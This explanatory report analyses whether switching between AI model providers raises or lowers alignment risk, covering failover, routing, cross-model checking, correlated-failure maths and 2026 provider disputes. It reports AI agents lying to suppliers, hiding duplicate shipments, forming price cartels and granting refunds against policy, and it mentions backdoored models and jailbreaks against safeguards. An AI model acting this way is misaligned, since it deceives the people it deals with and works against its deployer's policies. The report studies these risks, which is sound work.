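# Does switching between AI model providers reduce or add alignment risk?

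## What switching providers involves and which risks are at stake

Switching between AI model providers means running one application on language models from several companies and changing, by plan or automatically, which model the application uses. Language models are programs that take in and produce text, and providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop them and sell access to them. Organisations switch to keep working through outages, cut costs or get better answers. Switching for these reasons could make harmful or unintended behaviour by the models either more or less likely.

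An online shop might run its customer-service chat on a language model. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the shop's software sends the message, the order record and some standing instructions to the servers that run the provider's model. The model returns a reply, and sometimes also a command that the shop's software carries out, such as refunding $40. A model set up to take actions like this is called an agent. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that builds a provider's model into a product or process. The standing instructions are the system prompt, which Anthropic explains as "the set of instructions given to Claude" in its description of a small shop that one of its Claude models ran in the company's San Francisco office. The servers may belong to a third company, the host. Changing hosts doesn't change the model, so it does not count as switching providers.

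### Why the same instructions produce different behaviour

A provider first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The provider then trains it further to favour some kinds of answer over others, using examples, ratings and written rules that the provider chooses. This later training determines many behaviours that a deployer never specifies, such as how readily the model gives in to an insistent customer, how literally it interprets a rule, and when it refuses.

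The deployer adds its own instructions on top of the provider's training. In *State of AI Engineering*, a report based on usage records from more than a thousand customers of the monitoring company Datadog, system prompts make up 69% of the text going into models. The effect of these instructions depends on the model's training. If the shop tells the model to "refund damaged goods and use judgement in other cases", that judgement comes from the provider's training. So the shop runs trial conversations, finds that the model pays out too easily, adds a sentence to the instructions, puts a filter on payments above $100 and tries again. This work is part of safety tuning, which covers all the instructions, further training, filters and tests that a deployer fits to a particular model to make it behave acceptably.

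Models from different providers can behave differently on the same task. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on running businesses, built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation that puts a model in charge of a vending-machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs for each of three new models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, plus four games in which they competed. All three lied to suppliers, but their other misconduct differed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused customers' refunds but considered and rejected price-fixing about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote itself a note setting out a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

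Versions from the same provider also differed. Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. So a shop that stays with one provider also faces changes in behaviour when it upgrades.

These results come from a small number of runs in a setting that rewards only making money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes an earlier round in which models were told to make more money than the others, and messages to management got only an automated reply. The rates of misconduct would not carry over to a shop with a written refund policy and a supervisor. These limitations do less to explain the differences between models given the same task.

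### Four arrangements

The shop can bring in a second provider in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How often the model changes | Can the customer tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration: a planned, lasting replacement of one model by another | The shop's managers and engineers, each time | Every few months or years | Perhaps, from a change of tone |
| Failover: automatic use of a second model when the first is unavailable | Engineers write the rule in advance and software applies it | During an outage, for minutes or hours | Hardly; the reply may come late |
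| Per-request routing: software chooses a model for each request | The shop sets priorities and the software picks | From one message to the next, or within one task | No |
| Checking: one provider's model reviews what another's has produced | The shop, when it designs the system | Not at all; both models work on every checked request | No; only the final reply appears |

Migration leaves time for testing, though the work often takes weeks. Failover is automatic, so there is no time to test at the moment of the change. Under a typical rule, the software sends the request to the second provider if the first returns an error or doesn't respond within ten seconds. This can happen in the middle of a conversation.

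In per-request routing, software called a router chooses a model for each request from a pool. According to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026), a simple query may go to a small model and a complex one to a more expensive model, and companies set the priorities: cost, speed, performance, and which providers they trust with their data. The pool can be very large. OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, offered 400 models in May 2026. In *Why every company wants an AI model router right now*, Goldman (2026) describes some companies that write the routing rules themselves and others that let the software choose, sometimes separately for each step of an agent's work. One model may then look up the kettle order and another approve the refund, even though nobody at the shop picked either model for that customer.

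Providers also route some requests between their own models for safety reasons. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it arranged for cybersecurity requests to go to the weaker Opus 4.8 and for flagged biology requests to go to Opus 5. A deployer who has chosen one model by name can therefore receive answers from another.

Checking differs from the other three because the second model reviews the first model's work instead of replacing it. The shop sends the second model the conversation and the proposed refund, asks whether the payment fits the policy, and pays only if the answer is yes. Good figures for this practice are scarce. The closest comes from the software company F5, which found that 52% of organisations chain or orchestrate several models, according to International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). Chaining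 includes any sequence of models, such as one summarising a complaint for another to answer, so an unknown part of that 52% use one model to check another.

Failover and routing often run through a gateway, which is software or a service that holds the access keys and passes requests and answers between the application and several providers. Mozilla.ai, which offers a gateway called Otari, describes the appeal in *Stop Chasing New Models. Build Once and Access Them All*. The application sends every request in one format with one key, and the gateway handles the choice of provider, the providers' own keys and the fallback rules. The gateway supports more than 40 providers, and switching to a new model takes a change of settings. Mozilla.ai adds that teams must still assess quality, latency, privacy, reliability and price. It does not list how readily a model would pay an insistent customer,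 though "quality" could be read broadly enough to include that.

### Three kinds of failure

Failover exists to handle failed calls to a model. Datadog found that 2% of its customers' calls to models returned an error in March 2026. Nearly a third of those errors, about 8.4 million, occurred because customers had exceeded a provider's request limit. In February, the error rate was 5%, and request limits caused 60% of the errors.

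Sometimes the answer is wrong. Air Canada's chatbot, in a case that Fortune mentions, told customers about a refund policy that did not exist.

Sometimes a model gives an answer or takes an action that nobody responsible would endorse, even though nothing has broken and the model has the facts it needs. Amla (2026), of the consultancy Kyndryl, describes a customer who talked an AI customer-service agent into a refund against company policy, then left a glowing public review. Nobody had hacked the agent, but after registering the good outcome it began granting refunds more freely to satisfy customers, at the company's expense. Digital Today relays a similar case from Suja Viswesan, a vice-president at IBM. Both anecdotes come from companies that sell services to businesses adopting AI, and they show that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

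Alignment risk is the chance of this third kind of failure, in which a model acts against what its deployer, its users or the public would endorse, rather than being unavailable or making an ordinary mistake. These three parties can want different things. Amla's agent pleased customers but cost the company money, while Opus 5.5 protected its balance in the vending simulation by refusing customers refunds.

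A customer may be unable to tell an ordinary mistake from an alignment failure, since both can appear as a false statement. Andon Labs uses a workable test, which counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By this test, Opus 5.5 lied in one run when it was paying $1.35 per soda and, thirteen steps later, told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00.

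More capable models can still fail in this way. GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more in the simulation than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. A deployer who switches to the model with the best scores may get fewer wrong answers but worse conduct.

Failover, which sends a message to a second provider's model when the first provider fails, can do similar damage. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 messages a month and the first provider fails on 2% of them. Without failover, 2,000 customers see an apology and try again later, and the agent pays them nothing in the meantime. With failover, all 2,000 get a reply from a model for which the shop has never adapted its instructions. If that model wrongly pays out on one message in fifty, the shop makes 40 refunds it would not endorse. The net increase is smaller if the first model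 would also have wrongly paid some of these customers when they returned. The shop's availability figures improve even as these errors occur. Customers also tend to trigger rate limits during bursts of traffic, so the less familiar model receives many messages at once.

### How common multi-provider use is

The share of enterprises running three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%, according to a chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), a commentary in Fortune. A model family is a provider's line of related models, such as GPT or Claude. The chart is credited only to Messer, but the same two figures appear in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in January.

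The sample was 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, 88% of which had more than $1 billion. An outside vendor picked the executives from its own database, not at random, and they reported on their own companies. Wang and colleagues warn that the sample may over-represent advanced users of AI, and they disclose that their firm invests in OpenAI. Their 81% also covers model families "in testing or production", so it includes companies that use two families and are only testing a third. Messer's chart describes all of these companies as "running" three.

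Other figures are consistent with this but measure different things. Datadog finds that more than 70% of organisations use three or more models. It relies on usage records rather than executives' answers, but it would count an organisation that used three models from OpenAI alone. Datadog also reports that OpenAI's share fell from 75% to 63% in a year, while Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude gained 20 and 23 percentage points. IBM's *How to scale AI in 2026* again gives 81%, but this figure comes from separate research and refers to organisations using three or more generative models.

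Large companies commonly use several providers, but these figures don't measure how many switch between them. Wang and colleagues explain their result by the providers' different strengths. For example, a company may use Claude for programming and GPT for its chatbot without ever replacing one with the other. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In it, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year while keeping the application around it, but this figure includes upgrades from one provider's older model to its newer one.

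### The case for switching and the case against

Practitioners disagree about whether to use one AI model or several. In *Change*, a 2026 survey report from the document-storage company Box, 44% of respondents called using several models the best way to scale AI, 23% said they standardise on one, and 32% said it depends on the use.

The case for switching starts with the risk of depending on one provider. Messer defines a choke point as any place where a single party sets a company's price, options and speed. He compares today's AI contracts with Oracle's database language, in which companies wrote decades of business rules that they could not take elsewhere without rewriting them. In 2026, restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model led companies to rethink their reliance on one provider. Goldman describes a chief information officer who discovered late on a Friday that the model under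 a critical process might be gone by Monday. In Gibson (2026), *Why the rise of model routing is a bet against permanence*, Neil Dhar of IBM Consulting argues that what matters is whether an organisation can change when the best model changes.

The argument applies to alignment because nobody can be sure in advance how a model will behave, and a provider can change it. If an update makes a shop's agent start approving refunds without checking them, a shop with one provider must accept this or turn the agent off, while a shop with a tested alternative can move its customers to it the same day. Models trained separately by different companies may also have different weaknesses, so one model can catch what another misses.

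The opposing argument starts from the premise that a deployer has to learn a lot about a model before trusting it with money. Datadog observes that the same prompts, tools and workflows can produce different results across models, and that every model in use adds to the work of evaluation. Its customers adopt new models quickly and retire old ones slowly, so "model churn becomes a governance problem". Datadog, which sells monitoring, recommends gateways and continuous evaluation, and does not tell companies to stay with one provider.

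The argument for staying with one model is that the shop learns its weaknesses. After months of watching it, the shop knows which customers' stories fool it and which sentence in the instructions prevents that. This knowledge is a safeguard, and much of it no longer applies when the shop switches to another model. Each model the shop adds also increases the risk of a bad refund, because a fraudster who can keep trying needs only one model that will approve it. If the shop uses a single model, it at least knows which one to fix.

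## How the risks of several models combine

Adding a second model can raise the shop's risk, lower it or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how the shop combines the two models. Suppose a harmful output is a refund that no responsible person would endorse, and that model A gives one on 2% of requests and model B on 5%. These rates are illustrative, as is every other input without a source.

### One model answers each request

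The simplest arrangement divides the requests in fixed shares, whatever they contain. If a share w goes to A and the rest to B, and a and b are the two harm rates, then

harm rate = wa + (1 − w)b

Splitting messages evenly between the two models gives a bad-refund rate of 3.5%. At 100,000 messages a month, the shop pays 3,500 bad refunds, compared with 2,000 using A alone. The total is the same whether or not the two models fail on the same requests, because each request reaches only one of them.

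As Bhatti and Vaddina note in *False Floors* (2026), a study of routers meant to reduce harm, expected harm is linear in each model's share of requests, so no fixed split can do better than sending everything to the safest model. A company that splits its requests anyway needs another reason, such as price or doubt about which model is safer.

Failover splits requests between models very unevenly. If A is down 0.5% of the time and B takes over, the harm rate across all answered requests rises only from 2% to 2.015%.

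A router that reads each request can do better than any fixed split. Suppose it sends B a fifth of the requests, and on those requests A would have failed 6% of the time while B fails 3% of the time. Bhatti and Vaddina express the change from a fixed model as a product:

change in harm rate = share sent to B × (B's harm rate on that share − A's harm rate on that share)

With these numbers the change is 0.2 × (3% − 6%), or −0.6 percentage points. The overall rate falls from 2% to 1.4%, even though B is more harmful on average. If the router instead picks that fifth by price, and both models fail on it at their usual rates, the overall rate rises to 2.6%.

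*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that a system returning one of its models' answers fails at least as often as all of its models fail on the same request. Even a perfect router between A and B therefore cannot have a failure rate below the share of requests on which both fail.

### When both models fail on the same request

If the two models' failures are independent, both fail on 2% × 5% = 0.1% of requests. But some requests are harder than others. A well-forged photograph of a cracked kettle may fool both models, while a clumsy one fools neither. A correlation coefficient measures how strongly such failures coincide, from 0 for independence up to 1 for two models that fail on exactly the same requests. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, give the formula for a correlation r:

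both fail = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

At a correlation of 0.5, both models fail on about 1.6% of requests, sixteen times the rate if their failures were independent, and B fails on 81% of the requests on which A fails. A correlation of this size is plausible, since Chen measured average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 between models' wrong answers on two sets of test questions. Harmful actions may coincide more or less often than wrong answers do.

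The correlation between A's and B's failures cannot reach 1, because B fails more often than A. With failure rates of 2% for A and 5% for B, the highest possible correlation is about 0.62, which occurs when every request that makes A fail also makes B fail.

The same figure gives the share of requests on which at least one model fails. Adding the two harm rates counts the joint failures twice, so one subtracts them once:

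at least one fails = a + b − both fail

| How the shop uses the models | Harm rate if failures are independent | At correlation 0.5 | At the maximum, 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Fixed even split | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| A person can try both models | 6.9% | 5.4% | 5% |
| The shop pays only if both models agree | 0.1% | 1.6% | 2% |

When two models fail in similar ways, a company that relies on their agreement gains little protection from the second model. But the similarity helps a company whose customers can try both models, because the second model adds fewer new weaknesses.

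Chen proves that pools of three or more models can have the same individual failure rates and the same pairwise correlations but differ in how often every model fails. Suppose three models each fail on 20 of 1,000 requests, and every pair shares 10 failures. Those 10 might be the same for all three models, in which case no choice among them helps on those requests. Or each pair might share a different 10, so that at least one model gets every request right. A deployer who wants to know the limit for a large pool therefore has to count the requests on which every model fails.

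### A customer who can try both models

The 6.9% applies to someone who keeps trying until one model complies. This can happen even if the shop doesn't let customers choose a model. If a router picks between A and B at random for each message, a customer who sends the same story four times has an 87.5% chance of reaching both. Most customers write once and face the average rate of 3.5%, so a test that sends each request only once will miss the difference.

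The risk grows with the number of models in the pool. If ten models each comply with a fraudulent request 5% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one complies is 40%. Retrying can also work on a single model, because the model may answer the same message differently each time. If each fresh attempt at A has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 5.9%. Limiting repeated claims can therefore protect the shop about as well as removing B would.

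### Paying only when both models agree

In the checking arrangement, A proposes a refund and the shop pays only if B approves. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes the same design in shutdown systems as a fail-safe pair. Any disagreement triggers the safe action, so the pair is unsafe only if both halves are faulty. For the shop, the rate of bad refunds falls from 2% to between 0.1% and 1.6%, depending on how correlated A's and B's failures are. This assumes that B fails as often when checking as when answering customers. It might fail less often because it has only one proposal to judge, or more often if it accepts A's faulty reasoning.

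Shutting down is safe for a reactor, but refusing a refund is less clearly safe for a shop because it can wrong a customer with a genuine claim. If model A wrongly rejects 3% of genuine claims, model B wrongly rejects 4%, and their errors are independent, requiring both to approve turns away 6.9% of genuine claims. A shop that counts only the refunds it wrongly pays will overrate the arrangement.

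The software that compares the two verdicts can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include this possibility in their formula:

system failure = v + (1 − v) × joint failure of the models

where v is the failure rate of the combining rule. If the shop's comparison software wrongly pays on 0.1% of requests, and the models fail together on another 0.1%, the total is 0.2%. Better models cannot bring it below 0.1%.

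Tunctürk and colleagues tested a majority vote among models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models read saved web pages about nine chemicals and listed the official hazard statements, ten times for each chemical. On the seven chemicals with more than one statement, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 failures. The remaining one occurred when a server error removed Gemini from the vote. The software then required the other two models to agree, and Qwen had left out a statement.

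The vote was far better than the average model but no better than GPT-5-mini alone. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a combined system with the best single model, since a deployer who decides against combining models would still choose which one to use. Their data provide little evidence about whether the models' failures are correlated. If the failures were independent, both weaker models would be expected to fail in about three of the same runs. This never happened, but each model's failures clustered on a few chemicals, and so small a sample would often show no overlap by chance.

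These were reading errors, not alignment failures, but a server error could also affect the refund check. The shop has to decide what happens when B doesn't respond. If the software pays without B's approval, the shop is back to A's 2% whenever B is down. If it holds the payment, customers wait for their refunds.

### Outages with a shared cause

A failover system stops answering only when both services are down. If each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and their outages are independent, both are down 0.0025% of the time, or 13 minutes a year.

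Independence is a strong assumption for services that may rent the same data centres or depend on the same network companies. Reliability engineers often handle this with the beta-factor model, which divides each component's failures into a part of its own and a part that strikes the whole group at once. If q is the share of time each service is down and s is the shared fraction of that downtime, then

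both down ≈ (1 − s)²q² + sq

If a tenth of each service's downtime is shared, both are down about 0.05% of the time, or four and a half hours a year. Almost all of that comes from outages with a shared cause. The spare provider still removes nearly nine tenths of the downtime, but the shop gets about twenty times as much downtime as it would if the two services failed independently.

If a tenth of outages are still shared, adding a third provider would cut downtime by only about 11 minutes a year, because the shared outages would take it down too. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives the corresponding result for majority votes, showing that as the number of votes grows, the failure rate falls toward, but not below, the rate of shared failures.

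The one-tenth figure has some basis in engineering practice. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, reports that the checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 puts the shared fraction of failures at 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. The checklist was not designed for AI services, which could share a larger fraction. If half of the downtime were shared, both services would be down at the same time for 22 hours a year.

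Products from different companies can still share a design, as the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warns in its handbook for risk analysts. It cites a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, which were meant to back each other up. The handbook recommends the beta-factor model of shared failures mainly where data are scarce or a simple method will do, because that model ignores causes that disable only some of a group.

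On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about 34 minutes, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Public information had not established a common cause.

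Coincidence is hard to rule out without knowing how often each service fails. If failures are independent and each service is down 0.5% of the time, all three should be down together for half an hour about once in 500 years. If each has trouble 2% of the time, that should happen about once in seven years. A company using any two of these providers as main and backup could have lost both that morning.

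### Flaws that nobody has found

The harm rates of A and B describe failures that show up in tests. A model may also have a serious flaw that testing missed, such as approving any refund when a message contains a certain phrase. Suppose the shop splits its traffic equally among three providers' models, and each model has an independent 10% chance of such a flaw.

| Share of traffic exposed to a flaw | Chance with one provider | Chance with three |
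|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72.9% |
| One third | – | 24.3% |
| Two thirds | – | 2.7% |
| All | 10% | 0.1% |

Average exposure, the expected share of the shop's traffic that reaches a flawed model, is 10% in both columns. Worst-case exposure, the chance that at least one model in the pool is flawed, rises from 10% to 27%. Total exposure, the chance that every model in use is flawed, falls from 10% to 0.1%.

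The fall in total exposure depends heavily on independence. Chen's model of a shared shock gives the chance that all m models fail as

all fail = p + (1 − p)cᵐ

where p is the chance of a shared failure and c is each model's chance of failing when there is no shared failure. Suppose half of each provider's 10% risk comes from a shared source, such as the same corrupted training data. Average exposure is still 10%, worst-case exposure drops to 19%, and total exposure is 5%, fifty times the figure under independence.

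The right measure for the shop depends on how its losses add up. If each wrong refund costs $40 and the shop can absorb the loss, its total loss is proportional to the number of errors, so average exposure is the right measure. Using three providers leaves the expected loss unchanged, but makes both a month without errors and a disastrous month less likely. If the shop has good evidence that one model is safer than the others, it should use that one.

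Total exposure matters more when the shop could survive a partial failure but not a complete one. It might recover from wrong refunds on a third of its orders but go bankrupt if it made them on every order. Splitting the traffic then makes sense, even if one of the models has a slightly higher harm rate. It also leaves the shop with a sound model to move customers to once someone finds the flaw.

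The advice reverses when a single bad action is irreversible. Suppose the agent can also publish customers' addresses, and a flawed model does so once in 10,000 messages. With 100,000 messages a month, a flawed model that handles all the traffic will almost certainly publish addresses within the month, and one that handles a third of it still has a 96% chance of doing so. The chance of a leak in the first month is therefore about 10% with one provider and 26% with three. Splitting the traffic makes the shop more likely to use a flawed model and barely reduces the chance that such a model causes a leak.

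For much rarer flaws, the number of providers hardly matters. If a flawed model leaks the addresses once in ten million messages, cutting its traffic to a third cuts the risk from that model to about a third, and the chance of a leak in the first month is about 0.1% whether the shop uses one provider or three. The shop seldom knows how rare a flaw is. For irreversible actions, it does better to use one heavily tested model, or to require several models to agree, than to divide the work among them.

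If two models must both approve before the agent releases an address, the chance that both are flawed is 1% if their flaws are independent, and about 5% if half the risk is shared. Bishop reaches the same 1% for a pair of programs that each have a 90% chance of being fault-free. A majority vote among three such programs does worse, at about 3%, because any two faulty programs can outvote the sound one.

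*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the idea of agreement to cases where nobody can recognise a bad output by looking at it. The method picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and checks how likely each model was to give that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all the likelihoods. The number of lowest likelihoods it uses depends on how many models the deployer assumes are safe. If it accepts nothing after a set number of rounds, it gives no answer.

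Suppose two sound models would approve a fraudulent refund with probabilities of 1% and 2%, and a flawed one with a probability of 99%. A model picked at random would approve it 34% of the time. Kalai and colleagues' method also draws an answer from a random model, but it may reject that answer and draw again. If two models are assumed safe, it accepts a drawn approval 4.4% of the time, which is the average of the two lowest probabilities (1.5%) divided by the average of all three (34%). With up to three rounds, it approves the refund 2.6% of the time and gives no answer 12% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk never exceeds the average risk of the safest models multiplied by the number of rounds, or 4.5% here.

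In a small test with image generators, one source in three hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but the method returned none in 30 attempts. When limited to one round, the method returned no picture at all in 37% of cases, but it always returned a picture when allowed four rounds.

The method needs each model's probability for every candidate answer, and it will have no answer to return if the sound models rarely agree. Long free-form replies seldom overlap enough, so the method suits a yes-or-no decision on a refund better than a letter to the customer. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against planted triggers than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same trigger in several models, whereas the same jailbreak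 often works on many models.

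## What a second provider protects against

A company can lose access to a model because of an outage, or because the provider retires it, closes the company's account, changes the terms or obeys a government order. If the company loses only one model, another from the same provider may replace it, but if it loses the provider's whole service, it needs a second provider. Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 show the difference.

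### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations working on defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordering this arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

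Anthropic may have had some warning, but customers had none. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had tried to get the company to pause the release before sending the letter.

Anthropic's other models stayed available. The Next Web reported that developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's earlier Opus models. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, sued the government. In its complaint, Legion described Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). That is a strong claim about a model that had been on sale for three days. Any Anthropic model that Legion was using on 8 June still worked on 13 June.

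The suspension is therefore better evidence for keeping an older, tested model ready than for keeping a second provider. A suspension six months later might have disrupted customers more, because many would have adapted their instructions and filters to Fable 5 by then and stopped maintaining the old ones.

Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, though customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the Fable 5 user gets a notice and an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government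 early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained that the returned model blocked basic biology questions. A deployer who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days could not assume those results still held in July, because some requests now went to a different model.

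### The supply-chain-risk label

The earlier dispute concerned the whole company. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026, drawing on the court record). The department could not switch to another Claude model, so it needed another provider.

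The label still stands, though Anthropic is contesting it. The department based the designation on two laws. A federal judge in California set it aside under one of them on 27 August, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic petitioned against that ruling on 13 October. In late November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported.

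The ruling was based on a provider's power over its model's behaviour. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions for ever. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but held that motive was legally irrelevant. Any deployer depends in the same way on its provider's later decisions, and a second provider reduces that dependence.

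But a deployer who can leave a provider can also escape its safety restrictions. Anthropic's two bans may have frustrated the department while protecting other people. If the public would endorse the bans, replacing Claude with a model whose provider doesn't impose them raises alignment risk, even though the new model does more of what the deployer asks. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the replacement provider would also have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

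### Ordinary causes of loss

Most losses are less dramatic. The table sets the two disputes beside the commoner cases.

| Cause | Usual notice | Would another model from the same provider help? | Would a second provider help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model is down or over its request limit | None | Usually | Yes |
| The provider's whole service is down | None | No | Yes, unless the cause is shared |
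| The provider retires a model | Weeks or months | Usually, after testing | Yes, with more adaptation |
| The provider closes the account or cuts supply | Days or none | No | Yes |
| The provider changes the terms for one model | Varies | Usually | Yes, if its terms are better |
| The provider changes the terms for all its models | Varies | No | Yes, if its terms are better |
| A government restricts one model | None in June 2026 | Yes | Yes |
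| A government customer excludes a provider | 180 days in March 2026 | No | Yes |

On 10 June 2025, OpenAI had an outage of more than ten hours, which it traced to a routine operating-system update that disconnected many of its servers from the network. The outage affected both ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, so a company whose only backup was another OpenAI model could have lost access to both its main model and its backup. Request limits are easier to deal with because providers often set them separately for each model. A company that reaches a limit may need only a second model from the same provider, preferably one it has already tested.

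When a provider retires a model, deployers have time to prepare. In April 2025 OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 Preview and pointed them to its own GPT-4.1. A successor from the same provider usually accepts requests in the same format, but it can behave differently, as the two versions of Opus did in the vending simulation. A second provider gives the deployer another model to test, and to switch to if the successor is worse.

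If a provider closes a customer's account, the customer can't switch to that provider's other models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf, a programming software company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, said it had less than five days' notice. It looked for capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, and offered its users Google's Gemini at a discount. A second host was useful because Anthropic had not withdrawn the model itself, but it would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 everywhere.

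Anthropic also changed its terms for Fable 5, requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It admitted that the policy hurt its relations with customers. A law firm that had promised its clients no such storage could have stayed on an older Claude model that the rule did not cover. If Anthropic had extended the rule to all its models, the firm would have had to find another provider or change its promise to its clients.

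### Withdrawing a model that misbehaves

In the cases so far, the deployer has lost a model it wanted to keep. The more important case for alignment is a model that still works but that the deployer ought to stop using.

Suppose an update raises model A's rate of bad refunds from 2% to 10% of messages, and finding and testing a fix takes a month. If the shop gets 100,000 messages that month and leaves A running, it pays about 10,000 bad refunds. If it has already tested model B and measured a rate of 5%, it can switch at once and pay about 5,000. If it turns the agent off, it pays no bad refunds, but its customers get no service. It could also rush to an untested model, whose rate might be 1% or 20%.

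Model B helps here only because A's fault is so serious. If the update had raised A's rate only to 4%, moving everyone to B would have made matters worse. If the shop starts testing B only after it discovers the fault, B may not be ready before A is repaired. The shop therefore has to test B in advance, and again whenever B's provider changes it.

Having B ready may also let the shop act on weaker evidence. Suppose a manager sees three odd refunds. If switching to B takes an hour and loses little, the manager can switch first and investigate afterwards. If the only other choice is to close the chat, the manager will probably wait for more proof while the agent keeps paying refunds.

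The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the closest large example of a deployer without a tested alternative. Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. In March, Air Force Times (2026) carried a Reuters report that some staff were deliberately delaying the replacement and others were preparing to return to Claude after the dispute ended. Claude remained in use despite the label. Some people used Excel to do by hand what Claude had done, such as searching large datasets. One security executive estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

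The move went faster than estimated. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and the part that ran on Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence analysis and targeting, had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. It is unclear from public accounts whether the estimate was too pessimistic or the department shortened its usual checks.

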